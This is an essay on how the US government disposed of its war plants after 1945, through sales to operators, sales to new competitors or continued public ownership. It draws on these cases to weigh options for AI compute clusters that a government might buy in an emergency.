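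The sale recovered the plant's full cost, but the price doesn't include whatever Bethlehem gained during the war from the terms it won in 1941, which were softer than other steelmakers got. Jesse Jones, the head of the RFC, admitted that the 1941 deal was "none too good a contract". Durr resigned soon after the deal, writing that it would be fatal for the government to concede that it was weaker than any of its corporations.

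The Truman Committee pointed out that a manufacturer with government machines in its factory could not clear the floor for civilian work until the government let it move them. Selling the machines to the manufacturer in place removed that delay and saved the government the cost of hauling and storing them.

### Critics of government stakes in 2026

The government's purchases of shares have revived the objection to state ownership. Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, counts federal stakes in 40 companies, in industries that include chips, critical minerals, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Klaassen writes that, unlike past bailouts, these are "bids for control, without an exit strategy". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a similar complaint about emergency powers. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that administrations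 of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense to subsidize favored industries under that law.

Taft feared that the government would start its own businesses, whereas these critics mostly object to its buying into or subsidizing existing ones. Their reasoning would still apply to AI compute that the state bought in an emergency, and implies that the state should plan its exit early and sell. But it could support an open auction just as well as a sale to the operator, so the case for the operator depends on the practical arguments.

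### A public cluster in a private datacenter

Suppose the government pays for a large cluster of AI chips in an emergency and installs it in a cloud company's existing datacenter, where the company's engineers run it. Most of the practical arguments from 1945 would apply.

The cluster would depend on the building's power, cooling and network. A single rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, which many older datacenters cannot supply. The engineers on site would know the cluster's faults, and a new owner would have to hire them or learn those faults itself.

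Delay would also cost much more than it did with steelworks. After Japan's surrender, the United States took about seven months to put surplus policy and sales under one agency. In a wait that long, a $1 billion cluster that lost its value evenly over five years would lose about $117 million, while a $1 billion steelworks with a twenty-five-year life would lose about $23 million.

Homestead is an imperfect comparison because a steelworks needs its molten iron nearby, while a cluster can send its results anywhere over a network. Another firm could buy the chips, leave them in place, and pay the cloud company for space, power and maintenance, as customers of shared datacenters already do. It could also move the servers if it had somewhere suitable to put them. The cloud company's advantage would therefore be stronger for the building and the power connection than for the chips.

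Whether a rival could do this would depend on the original contract. Unless it obliged the cloud company to host the next owner, the company could refuse, or charge so much that nobody else would bid.

### How an option keeps other bidders away

The main objection to the whole approach is that a plant's contract terms and location can settle who buys it before any auction. Packard's lease let it buy the machinery at a formula price, so outsiders would have had a chance only if Packard thought the machinery was worth less. Other contracts promised the operator the plant if it matched or beat every other offer. The Truman Committee found many contracts of both kinds.

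Giving the operator a right to match the highest bid can lower that bid, because the operator knows the plant better than anyone else. Suppose a plant is equally likely to be worth $50 million or $30 million to any buyer, and only the operator knows which. If an outsider bids the average, $40 million, the operator will match the bid if the plant is worth $50 million and let the outsider overpay by $10 million if it is worth $30 million. A careful outsider therefore bids no more than $30 million, and the operator can match that bid to get a $50 million plant for $30 million.

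Sealed bids without the right to match would do better. The operator would then have to offer more than $30 million for a good plant or risk losing it. An option at a fixed $40 million would also do better in this example, because the operator would pay $40 million for a good plant and leave a bad one to be sold for $30 million.

Location alone can have a similar effect. TIME described the Pennsylvania plants as "virtually earmarked" for Carnegie-Illinois from the beginning. But operators sometimes lost the plants they ran. Republic ran the government's $28 million blast furnace and coke plant in Cleveland during the war and afterward under an interim lease. According to TIME, the furnace supplied Republic's Cleveland mills, which freed iron from its other furnaces for hundreds of foundries in the Northeast. After Republic's president bargained with the WAA for a year, Henry Kaiser, the last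 major independent steelmaker in the West, made a deal for the plant instead.

Kaiser said Republic had "tried to blackjack the Government" into a low price, according to TIME's *Feudin' & Fussin'*. He was hardly neutral, but the year of haggling counts against the claim that selling to the operator is quick. The WAA could turn Republic down because another company was willing to take the plant.

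### Whether the plants needed an option

Defenders of purchase options reply that without the options, companies might not have agreed to run the plants, leaving nothing to auction. Operators clearly cared how long they could keep a plant. When U.S. Steel first turned down Geneva, its main stated reason was a five-year legal limit on leases of large government metals plants, TIME reported. But that decision concerned peacetime use, and companies weighing a war contract in 1940 had other worries.

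The evidence from 1940 is weaker than the reply suggests. The prospect of owning its engine plant outright was not enough for Curtiss-Wright. Companies came forward once the government took the risk that the plants would be worthless after the war. Steinmeyer writes that the DPC "often" included an option to buy, so some operators signed without one.

The reply is more persuasive for equipment inside a company's own works. A steelmaker would have been foolish to let the government put a blast furnace inside its mill if a competitor could later buy it. Giving the steelmaker an option to buy the furnace did little to reduce competition, because few competitors could have used it anyway. The same option reduced competition more at a self-contained plant, which a rival could have run.

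In ordinary times, the government would have less need to offer operators an option to buy AI datacenters, because cloud companies already build them with private money. Chip factories built during a blockade of Taiwan would be more like the engine plants of 1940, and their operators would probably ask for an option. If the government had to agree, it could offer a formula price instead of a right to match other bids, provided it kept good enough records of its spending to calculate that price.

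## The case for selling to new competitors

The War Assets Administration (WAA) turned Republic Steel down and made a deal with Henry Kaiser for the Cleveland blast furnace. Many senators and New Deal officials wanted sales of that kind to be standard practice. They argued that taxpayers had paid for the plants and carried the risk, so the public should get a more lasting benefit than the money from a sale. A new steelmaker or aluminum producer could bring prices down for years, which might be worth more to the country than a higher sale price for one factory.

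Senator Joseph O'Mahoney of Wyoming made this case to Will Clayton, the cotton merchant then in charge of surplus property policy, at a hearing in August 1944. By Steinmeyer's account, O'Mahoney thought Clayton was treating the plants like an owner who wanted the best price quickly. The senators wanted "to get the best results for the people of the United States".

### Why the highest bid can be the wrong one

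An established firm may outbid a newcomer because it would run the plant better, or because it wants to keep the plant from a rival. Time reported that Kaiser told the Senate's Small Business Committee that rich companies could buy the best government plants with high bids and then close less efficient plants of their own. The country would then gain little capacity from the plants it had paid for.

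Suppose a steel plant is worth $40 million to a newcomer. An established steelmaker would earn only $35 million from running it, but would lose $15 million on its other mills if the newcomer bought the plant and pushed prices down. The steelmaker would therefore pay up to $50 million, and would win an auction at a little over $40 million. The Treasury would get about $5 million more than if the steelmaker had bid only what it could earn from the plant. But steel buyers would miss out on lower prices, and the plant would go to the firm that would earn less from running it.

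Paying to keep a newcomer out works best in an industry with very few firms. Where there are many, one firm would have to bear the whole cost, while all of them would benefit from the higher prices.

Clayton did not want the sales to favor anyone. In testimony in U.S. Congress' *Post-War Economic Policy and Planning* (1944), he argued that "Price preferences to any group are just as much gifts of public funds" as cash would be, and that Congress should make such gifts in separate laws. In the example, a grant of just over $10 million to the newcomer would have the same effect as selling it the plant for $40 million, and everyone could see the cost. But Congress would have to pass the grant before it knew which plants would attract a newcomer or how much the established firm would bid.

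Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, went much further and proposed giving the plants to returning veterans to own and run. He feared that they would otherwise be "throttled by monopoly", according to Time. Time described most industrialists as torn between wanting a new plant cheap and dreading that a competitor would get one.

### The Smaller War Plants Corporation's figures

Congress set up the Smaller War Plants Corporation in 1942 to steer war work to small manufacturers. Its 1946 report to the Senate, *Economic Concentration and World War II*, found that 100 companies had received about two-thirds of the value of the main war contracts. Companies with 10,000 or more workers employed about 13 percent of manufacturing workers in 1939 and about 30 percent in 1944.

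The corporation also looked at the 250 largest manufacturers, which had owned about 65 percent of the country's manufacturing facilities before the war. Adding the usable government plants they had been running brought their share to about 66.5 percent.

The jump in the employment figures is less alarming than it looks because much of it came from aircraft and shipbuilding, which were already shrinking by 1946. The ownership figure had hardly moved. The numbers do suggest a missed opportunity to reduce concentration, which would have fallen if other firms had bought the plants but stayed about the same if the big firms running them had.

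Maury Maverick, the corporation's chairman, had made a similar point to Congress in June 1944. He accepted that the rush of war had excused giving most contracts to the 100 largest producers, but argued that this excuse did not apply to surplus, which the government was selling because it did not need it for the war.

### What Congress wrote in 1944

The Surplus Property Act (U.S. Congress, 1944) listed twenty aims, several of which favored newcomers. Sellers were to discourage monopolistic practices, strengthen small firms, foster "new independent enterprise", and sell promptly but "without fostering monopoly or restraint of trade".

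Price is the last objective listed in the Act. The goal in Clayton's draft had been "the highest obtainable return" consistent with a healthy competitive economy. The goal in the final Act was only fair value, "as nearly as possible" and "except as otherwise provided", and the Act did not define fair value. It also let agencies sell without competitive bids. In September 1945 the Surplus Property Board used this freedom in its rules for plants, which gave wartime operators no preference and let the seller pass over the highest bidder if another buyer better served the Act's aims. Buyers had to certify that they wanted the plant for their own use.

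The Act also let other federal agencies buy first, at fair value, followed by states and local governments. Veterans starting small businesses were to have "suitable preferences" where feasible. The Act protected small firms against discrimination and put buyers of small lots ahead of buyers of large ones.

Small firms' best chance of getting surplus was through the Smaller War Plants Corporation, which could buy it with a federal agency's priority, resell it to them, and lend them money to buy and run a plant. Maverick had asked for powers like these in June, along with wide advertising, small lots and sales on credit. Clayton's advisers had voted him down "with a minority of one", preferring to leave such things to regulations. Maverick thought a clause expressing "a sort of a horror of monopoly" was only a speech unless the law specified what officials had to do.

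Maverick also expected small lots to bring in more money in total, because more people could bid. That is plausible for shoes, but nobody can sell a blast furnace in small lots. Maverick had a better idea for factories, which was to have the corporation identify plants that several small firms could share and arrange the sharing. Steinmeyer considers this a proposal "with real merit", but Congress left it out.

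The Act relied on reports and advice for the largest plants. The Board had to report to Congress on twelve classes of property, excluding plants that had cost less than $5 million. In eight of these classes, including steel, aluminum and synthetic rubber, it could not sell until thirty days after the report, though it could lease for up to five years. Any agency that began negotiating to sell property that had cost $1 million or more had to notify the Attorney General, who had up to ninety days to advise whether the sale would violate the antitrust laws. Neither Congress nor the Attorney General had to approve a sale, although Steinmeyer describes both steps as approvals.

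The antitrust test was also narrow. Until 1950 the main law on mergers covered buying a rival's shares but not its factories, so a sale could leave an industry as concentrated as ever without breaking the law. When Congress arranged to sell the synthetic rubber plants in 1953, it used a wider test, asking whether a sale would "tend to create or maintain a situation inconsistent with the antitrust laws", according to the text on Justia. Federal property law still uses that test for large sales.

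The Act had two further gaps. It did not change any valid contract without the contractor's consent, so an operator with a purchase option still had a claim that no newcomer could match. In June, Attorney General Francis Biddle had objected to a clause in Clayton's draft that might have confirmed these options, possibly including rights of first refusal, and wanted Congress to remove or clarify it. The reporting rule also excluded government equipment that was inside a private plant and could not run economically on its own. This exclusion probably covered much of what Carnegie-Illinois bought in Pennsylvania.

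### When the aims conflict

An established company might offer $30 million in cash for a steelworks and reopen it in three months, while a new company might offer $20 million over twenty years and need a year. The Act's aims of preventing monopoly and encouraging new enterprise would favor the new company, but its aims on employment, promptness and fair value would favor the established one. The Act did not rank its aims, so officials could not tell how much money, or how many months of lost wages, a new competitor was worth.

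A rule against monopoly could work against newcomers. Representative Wright Patman's earlier bill would have stopped any company from buying more of a surplus item in a year than it had bought in the year before Pearl Harbor. New firms had bought nothing that year, so the bill would have barred them from buying any surplus.

President Roosevelt signed the Act despite doubting that it would work. He agreed with its aims but feared that its "elaborate restrictions" would delay getting people back to work. Guy Gillette, the Surplus Property Board's first chairman, complained of "unworkable priorities", and officials repeatedly told Congress that they could not run prompt and orderly sales with so many aims and rules.

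In 1948 the Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments declared itself in "complete disagreement" with the excuse. It accepted that selling everything to anyone at the best price would have been much easier, but thought the damage to the economy would have far outweighed the extra money. It also thought that agencies organized around what Congress wanted could have sold faster.

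The committee was defending a law that Congress had written, but its cases support its argument. In Chicago, the WAA handed the largest factory in the world to a company whose finances it had not checked, which the Act's aims did not force it to do. Steinmeyer also thinks the Act was workable under good administrators, and that none of the actual administrators seriously pursued its social aims. Officials cannot have lost much time on aims they mostly ignored, though the required reports, notices and priorities could still have slowed them down. The committee also did not explain how to choose between a rich bidder and a new one.

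Before the war, one company made all the country's new aluminum. The sales did bring in competition, and a newspaper column in Utah Digital Newspapers later counted "three lusty competitors".

### Biddle's lease

Biddle had a plan that would have eased the conflict between price and competition. According to Time's *Surplus Property*, he wanted to sell the plants for what they were worth in peacetime use, regardless of what they had cost. To determine that value, the government would lease each plant to a business for three to five years, then set a price based on the profits the plant had made.

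For a firm short of cash, the timing of the purchase matters most. It pays rent during the lease, so it can spend its own money on wages and materials. By the time it has to buy, it has several years of accounts to show a bank. If it has earned $1 million a year and the price is $10 million, it could borrow the full amount at 4 percent and repay it over twenty years at about $740,000 a year from the plant's earnings.

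The lease also delays the purchase until the buyer has a better idea of what the plant can earn. Nobody knew in 1945 what a bomber factory would earn making cars, and a wrong guess that a big company could survive might have ruined a small one. The weakness of the lease is that a tenant who expects to buy has a reason to report low profits.

Kaiser's plan was similar. Buyers would lease first, then get an option to buy once they had provided a guaranteed number of jobs. A small company might win a plant by promising more jobs than a big one, even if it could never have won on price. The government's Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) did give Kaiser-Frazer, a new carmaker, a five-year lease on easy terms for the $100 million Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan. Ford had run the plant during the war. Time put the rent at $500,000 for the first year, or half a percent of the plant's cost,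 rising later to $1.2 million.

AI chips would lose most of their value during a lease of this length. If a $1 billion cluster lost its value evenly over five years, it would be worth $200 million after a four-year lease, so the choice of tenant would matter more than the choice of buyer.

### Open access to publicly backed AI compute

Present-day efforts to widen competition with public money mostly concern who may use a machine while it is running. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers free time on public and donated computers. The CREATE AI Act, a bill introduced in 2023, proposed to make the resource permanent and to admit some small firms with federal research funding. EuroHPC offers start-ups and small companies free time on its AI machines for research and innovation. The research computing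 coalition CASC asked in its letter to Argonne that small institutions be able to reserve time together. This arrangement resembles Maverick's shared factory, and computing is much easier to share than a factory floor.

Terms of sale can shut out small users without anyone intending it, as Lux shows. Outside customers there must buy at least 175,000 node-hours every six months, which equals renting about 40 servers, or 320 chips, around the clock. At an illustrative $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $2.8 million. The 1944 Act directed sellers to offer lots as small as normal commercial practice allowed. Cloud companies commonly rent out single chips by the hour, so the minimum at Lux is far too high by that standard.

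A government selling a cluster could attach a similar duty to the sale. If the new owner had to sell a fifth of the computing time to small firms and researchers at half the market price, it would lose a tenth of its revenue. If running costs take 40 percent of revenue, its cash earnings would fall by a sixth, and buyers would probably lower their bids by about as much. The public would still be making a gift, as Clayton complained, but many users would share it, whereas a discount for one newcomer would give it all to one firm.

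Such a duty needs oversight. An owner that trains its own AI models competes with some of its customers and could put their computing jobs at the back of the queue. Customers with cheap hours could resell them at the market price. The Surplus Property Board's own-use certificate was meant to stop this kind of speculation.

Even without a new law, chips that a US agency owned outright would be subject to an order of priority similar to the one from 1944. Surplus federal equipment generally goes first to other agencies and then to states, which can pass it on to schools, nonprofits and some small businesses. Whatever is left goes on public sale. This order would help researchers more than it would help a start-up hoping to rival the large cloud companies.

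### What a newcomer would need besides the machine

The plant at Henderson, Nevada, cost about $140 million and was the largest magnesium plant in the world. It stopped making magnesium in 1944. Its only likely future was clearly in chemicals, and a chemical maker would need cheap electricity. The Senate committee found that the disposal agencies had still not taken adequate steps to secure that electricity more than three years after production stopped. Maintaining the plant had cost about $2.4 million a year in the meantime.

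A datacenter without a power contract would be even harder to sell. The government could avoid Henderson's problem by holding the power contract and grid connection itself and transferring both with the building. If the wartime operator holds them, a newcomer may be bidding for a datacenter it cannot power.

In 1946 the War Assets Administration (WAA) agreed to lease the Dodge-Chrysler engine plant in Chicago, built for about $200 million, to Preston Tucker's new car company, with an option to buy. The deal ran into trouble over money. Tucker sent a personal check for $150,000 when his account held $2,000 or $3,000, and the WAA never cashed it. The company held the plant for some ten months without paying rent, while $24 million of machine tools sat there and could not be sold. For part of that time the WAA was paying Tucker to look after the building. At least four WAA officials went to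 work for the company, including one who had led the negotiations. Tucker eventually built about fifty cars.

The WAA could have checked Tucker's finances before handing over the plant, so its case is a poor argument against newcomers in general. But it shows that a lease on easy terms can tie up a plant for as long as a bad sale.

A newcomer to AI compute would need a lot of cash even if the chips were free. A cluster drawing 100 megawatts uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $53 million, before any wages or repairs. The newcomer would also need engineers, most of whom would be working for the company that ran the cluster in the emergency. The government could require that company to support the new owner for some months and not to block its staff from moving to the new owner.

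Customers may be easier to arrange than in 1945, because the government would probably still need some computing. If it sold the cluster and contracted to buy some of its computing time in the same deal, the newcomer could borrow against that contract.

The hardest expense for a new competitor would be replacing the chips. A steelworks bought cheaply in 1946 could compete for twenty-five years, but a cluster bought cheaply would need new chips within about five. The company would have to raise the money to buy them at full price while competing with rivals that buy new chips every year. If it couldn't, the government would have paid for a competitor that lasted about as long as the original chips. The site and its power connection would last much longer, so a government that wanted a lasting competitor would do better to discount those.

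## The case for keeping the plant in public ownership

A government can also keep the plant and continue leasing it out, hire a different company to run it, or run it itself. Supporters say that taxpayers should keep what they paid for, and that an owner, unlike a customer, can keep a plant open at a loss when a shortage threatens and can replace an operator that overcharges.

Clifford Durr, the lawyer behind the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) lease, made most of this case before the corporation existed. *Public Factories* (Dodge and Sitaraman 2026) describes a June 1940 memo in which Durr gave four reasons for public ownership: the government deserved to keep property it had paid for, ownership would hold down war profits, the government could choose where the plants went, and it could decide after the war whether to keep them.

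Joel Dodge and Ganesh Sitaraman of Vanderbilt University want the United States to build public factories again. They argue that these factories give the public more than subsidies do. A subsidized firm can drop a project when the market worsens, or go bankrupt and leave the government with no right to keep the factory running. The government collects rent on a public factory and can lease it to someone else if the tenant fails.

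Supporters of public ownership also argue that public production can be cheaper because the state need not earn a profit, borrows at lower rates and sometimes pays no tax. In 1910 the secretary of war, Jacob Dickinson, reported that the Army made weapons for less than private firms charged, and attributed the difference to the lack of a profit margin. Some of these savings only shift costs to taxpayers. A factory that pays no tax reduces Treasury revenue, and the government borrows at lower rates because taxpayers will repay its debts even if the factory fails, a risk for which a private lender would charge. The savings are real where private suppliers face little competition and can charge far more than their costs.

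For that reason Durr wanted to keep some of the war plants as "yardsticks". Officials who know what it costs to make aluminum are harder to overcharge for it. New York City learned this after it closed its last municipal asphalt plant in 1973, expecting private firms to do the job more efficiently. Within a few years legislators accused the suppliers of collusion, and more than a dozen companies were eventually convicted of rigging bids and fixing prices. The city opened a new plant in 1981 and added a second in 2010. It could afford to replace an asphalt plant, but a steelworks would be too expensive for a city to replace.

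The federal government had sold nearly all its steel plants by the end of 1946. In January 1949 President Truman, facing a steel shortage, asked Congress for power to build new ones if the industry would not expand, and cited the DPC as the model. A recession eased the shortage that spring before Congress acted, and the Korean War brought it back. Dodge and Sitaraman treat this as a missed opportunity. Keeping the mills would have given Truman plants he could expand without the industry's consent, but it would not by itself have increased output, because the mills were still making steel after they were sold.

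### The planners' hope of full employment

Economists at the National Resources Planning Board, a White House advisory body, wanted the government to keep most of the war plants, either as partnerships with industry or as public corporations. Many people expected the Depression to return when war orders stopped. Steinmeyer writes that those who favored keeping the plants wanted to assure full employment, guard against poverty and weaken the power of business.

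A private owner closes a plant that loses money, but a public owner can also count what the town would lose. If a plant loses $2 million a year, and closing it would leave 2,000 people idle who would otherwise each produce $1,200 worth of goods a year, the country is $400,000 a year better off with the plant open. This is true only while those people can't find other work. After 1945 most displaced workers could, and unemployment stayed at about 4 percent from 1946 to 1948.

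Steinmeyer also claims that even the "wildest New Deal dreamer" never seriously thought the government could keep the plants. Durr and the planning board did propose it, but the claim is a fair judgment of their chances. Congress abolished the board in 1943, and other officials at the DPC had already written purchase options into many of the leases.

Dodge and Sitaraman include Harold Ickes's plan to give the plants to veterans among the alternatives to privatization, but it too would have ended government ownership. Ickes said the government might have to appoint the first directors, but after that, Time reported, there would be "no special relations" between it and the enterprise.

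### What a contract leaves out

Selling the plant under a strict contract can fail to secure the benefits of public ownership. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why. If a contract could cover every eventuality, it would not matter who owned the plant. No contract can, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

In their model, the manager of a facility can make two kinds of effort. Effort *e* cuts costs by an amount *c* but does harm *b* to quality. Effort *i* produces improvements worth *β* after paying for them. The two sides cannot write either into the contract beforehand.

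A private owner can make the cuts without approval. To be paid for an improvement, the owner must bargain with the government, and the two split the gain equally. A public manager needs approval for both cuts and improvements. The government can also replace the manager and still use part of the manager's idea, so the two bargain over only a share of the gain, *λ*, between 0 and 1. Owners and managers add effort until the last unit, which costs 1, brings them a return of 1. A prime marks the gain or harm from that last unit.

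| | Effort on cutting costs | Effort on improving quality |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λβ′/2 = 1 |

The private owner's first condition omits the harm, b′, so the private owner cuts too much. The public manager considers the harm but puts too little effort into everything.

Suppose that skimping on maintenance would save $10 million and do $8 million of harm, and that working out how to do it would take $3 million of effort. Society would lose $1 million, but a private owner would gain $7 million and go ahead. A public manager would get at most half of the $2 million net gain, which is less than the effort, and would not do it. Now suppose an improvement is worth $10 million and takes $4 million of effort. The private owner would get $5 million for the improvement and make it. A public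 manager with a *λ* of one half would get $2.5 million and would not make it.

Public ownership therefore works best where cutting costs would do serious harm that a contract cannot forbid, and where innovation matters less. Hart and his co-authors favor private production of weapons, because a buyer can specify and test how a weapon must perform and because innovation matters a great deal. They favor public ownership of the armed forces. A private company that held the country's nuclear weapons could withhold them in an emergency until the government paid, and the government could not act until the company had clearly breached its contract, whereas it can dismiss a suspect general at once.

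By that reasoning, the government was right to give up ownership of most war plants. The exceptions would be plants whose output it cannot do without in a crisis and cannot get elsewhere.

Hart and colleagues also drop the assumption that politicians are honest. A corrupt politician will privatize too much, because a buyer will pay a bribe for a low price, while one who wants workers' votes will privatize too little. Officials disposing of a large plant could face both pressures at once, from an operator who wants to buy it cheaply and townspeople who want it kept open.

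In a footnote, they treat a company with the right to operate a facility for a number of years as its owner for those years. This matters a great deal for plants that the government owns and a contractor runs. Because the government holds title, it gets the plant back when the contract ends, but until then it has only the control that the contract reserves for it.

The model assumes that public managers are easier to replace than private ones. *Soft Budget Constraints and the Property Rights Theory of Ownership* gives a different reason for their weak incentives: governments have good reasons to cover their own facilities' losses, and managers who lack control know this. If so, greater job security would not make public managers try harder, but a budget that the government could credibly refuse to top up might.

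### Muscle Shoals, 1918–1933

Congress authorized public nitrate plants in 1916 because the United States depended on Chile for the nitrates in its explosives. President Wilson chose Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama, where a dam could supply the power. A subsidiary of American Cyanamid built the larger of two plants there, and the war ended before that plant had made anything for the front.

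Politicians argued over Muscle Shoals for the next fifteen years. The Wilson administration proposed a government corporation to make fertilizer. Henry Ford offered $5 million for the nitrate plants and wanted a hundred-year lease on the dam's power. Senator George Norris fought off the sale, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover each blocked his bills for public operation. The government kept Muscle Shoals through the 1920s mainly because no other plan could win a majority. In 1933 Roosevelt made it part of the new Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), with orders to sell power and make cheap fertilizer.

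The TVA began making fertilizer in 1934 but largely stayed out of the commercial market, which disappointed the congressmen who had wanted a public competitor. It concentrated on developing better products and testing them on selected farms. Manufacturers still complained of unfair competition. Dodge and Sitaraman report that by 1977, processes the TVA had developed accounted for more than 75 percent of the fertilizer used in the United States. Starting in the 1970s, presidents narrowed the program to research, and in 1990 the TVA permanently closed the fertilizer plants without selling them. The dam still makes electricity for the TVA, which is the country's largest public power provider.

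### Munitions plants without a peacetime customer

After 1945 the armed forces kept some plants because they could not sell them. *Forging the Sword* (Shiman and Webster, 1997) explains that a factory built to fill shells or bore gun barrels is busy in wartime but can rarely make a profit in peacetime. The government still needed such plants for the next emergency, so it either ran them at low output or shut them and paid for their upkeep.

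The government also kept closing its own military plants. Its share of military industry shrank from the Korean War onward, as much because of policy as performance. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration ruled that federal agencies should not make anything for their own use that they could buy from private firms. Robert McNamara tightened the rule as defense secretary. In 1968 he closed the Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, which dated from the 1790s, and bought rifles from Colt. Shiman and Webster list 19 Army ammunition plants that the Defense Department owned in 1996. Dodge and Sitaraman count at least five contractor-run ones today.

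Owning a plant can give the government leverage over the company that runs it. The government still owns the Lake City plant in Missouri, which makes rifle cartridges. Remington ran it from 1941, Olin took over in 1985, Alliant Techsystems in 2001 and Olin again in 2020. The machines stayed in place each time, so companies could compete to run the plant without having to build one. Ownership probably gives the government much less leverage at Air Force Plant 4 in Fort Worth, Texas, where Lockheed Martin builds the F-35 fighter, because no other company has the designs and experience to build that aircraft.

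The retained plants could also expand quickly. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Army's plant in Scranton, Pennsylvania, run by General Dynamics, made much of the artillery ammunition that the United States sent there. The Army opened another public plant, in Mesquite, Texas, in 2024.

### Synthetic rubber, sold in 1955

The US government built more than fifty plants to make synthetic rubber and its ingredients after Japan took the countries that grew natural rubber. The plants made over 700,000 tons in 1944, compared with Germany's 109,000. Tire, oil and chemical companies, including Firestone, Goodyear, Goodrich and Standard Oil, ran them.

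In 1948 Congress decided to keep the synthetic rubber plants it still needed in public ownership. It feared losing natural rubber again and expected private owners to close the plants as soon as natural rubber became cheap. It also required manufacturers to use a minimum amount of synthetic rubber. When the Korean War began in 1950, the price of natural rubber roughly quadrupled within a year, while the government kept selling its main synthetic rubber at around 25 cents a pound. This is probably the best example of a retained war plant doing what Durr had wanted.

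Public ownership ended because policy changed. Eisenhower had promised to resist the "creeping socialism" of government enterprises, and by the mid-1950s the industry was established and had customers. Congress passed a disposal law in 1953, and in the spring of 1955 the government sold most of the remaining plants for more than $250 million, many of them to the companies that had been running them. The whole program had cost about $700 million, but that figure includes plants the government had already closed or sold.

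Critics of the program also charged that public factories invite political interference. Dodge and Sitaraman report the claim that oil companies influenced officials to make rubber from petroleum when alcohol would have been quicker. Others reply that petroleum cost half as much. Both may be true, since in 1942 the country needed speed more than savings.

### The atomic plants

The Army owned the factories that made the material for the first atomic bombs. On January 1, 1947, it transferred them to the Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency. The law made the commission the sole owner of plants producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and set strict rules on secrecy. Congress had argued at length about whether soldiers or civilians should be in charge, but had hardly discussed selling the plants. Companies kept running them under contract, with Union Carbide at Oak Ridge and General Electric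 at Hanford in Washington State. The federal government still owns the remaining weapons plants, and contractors still run them.

Uranium enrichment, by contrast, was privatized because it had acquired commercial customers, the electric utilities. By the 1990s the government's two working enrichment plants, at Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, were using a 1940s process that needed far more electricity than the centrifuges of their European rivals. Congress moved the business into a government corporation in 1993, and in July 1998 the government sold it on the stock market for about $1.9 billion. The buyers got the business and leases on the plants, while the Energy Department kept title to both sites and most of the cleanup costs.

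The sale involved a conflict of the kind Hart and his co-authors describe. The company, USEC, was also the government's agent for buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads, so every Russian shipment displaced uranium it could have made itself. The economist Joseph Stiglitz, who had chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, opposed the privatization for this reason. In 1999 USEC asked for federal help with its losses on the deal and considered giving up its role as agent. It stayed on, and the purchases finished as planned in 2013.

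USEC stopped enriching uranium at Portsmouth in 2001 and at Paducah in 2013, and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. Ten years later Congress voted $2.7 billion to rebuild American enrichment, which supporters of public ownership can fairly cite. But a public owner would have inherited the same outdated plants, and would have had to buy centrifuges or close the plants too.

All four sites that the Energy Department picked for private datacenters in 2025 once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission. The government could offer the land again because it had never sold it.

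### How the skeptics are answered, and when to stop

Skeptics say public factories will be badly run because no shareholder loses money when they perform poorly, the Treasury covers their losses, and politicians use them to provide jobs. Dodge and Sitaraman answer that American public factories have mostly covered their costs, and that large private firms also expect bailouts. They cite Stacy Kole and Harold Mulherin's 1997 study of German and Japanese companies' American subsidiaries, which the U.S. government seized in the Second World War. Those firms grew and earned about as much as their private competitors.

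That is encouraging, but the seized firms were already established businesses in competitive industries, where even critics expect public ownership to do the least harm. A plant that is the sole supplier of its product has no competitors to keep it in check. Dodge and Sitaraman themselves call the wider evidence mixed.

The other objection is that nothing limits the number of public factories or how long they last. Dodge and Sitaraman offer no limiting principle. They reply that governments have used public factories mainly for essential goods, monopolized goods and things only the state buys, and have sold or closed many of them. But they also attribute many of those sales and closures to Cold War hostility to state enterprise, which they hope has faded. If it has, past sales and closures are a poor guide to how readily the government would sell or close new factories.

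They do suggest safeguards. A law could set an end date, or end public ownership when the government declares the emergency over. An independent commission could draw up a list of factories to close or sell, which Congress would have to accept or reject as a whole, as it did with military bases after the Cold War. An end date or a commission looks safer than waiting for the government to declare the emergency over, because American states of emergency can last for decades. The one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force in 2025.

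Supporters of public ownership say that if the government does sell, it should choose a buyer who can make the plants more productive without making the industry more concentrated. They also want it to sell gradually and lease out the plants in the meantime. Selling gradually makes sense for steelworks, but AI chips lose value so fast that the rent would have to be high to justify the delay.

### Public ownership of AI compute

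The most direct demand for public ownership of datacenters comes from the AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters*. The institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, would prefer to ban datacenters on federal land. Failing that, it wants public research institutions to own and run all of them and use them for research, including on alternatives to ever-larger AI models. It would also forbid using them for weapons research, other defense work, predictive policing or immigration enforcement.

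The proposal would reverse the Energy Department's present terms at Oak Ridge, under which the tenant pays for and owns everything. Congress would have to provide the money, which would mean billions of dollars for a center like the one Argonne plans. The ban on defense work would also rule out much of the computing a government would want in a war. The proposal suits peacetime research, and a government that had bought its chips for military use could adopt it only after the emergency.

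*The National Security Case for Public AI*, a 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the research center that Sitaraman directs, made a broader case. It called for "publicly-provided, -owned and -operated layers" of AI, including cloud computing, data and models, together with utility-style regulation of private AI firms. Its argument is close to Durr's. A government with its own capacity has a yardstick for contractors' prices and does not depend on a company whose owner may disagree with its policy. The report's example of such dependence was Elon Musk's control of the Starlink satellite network during the war in Ukraine.

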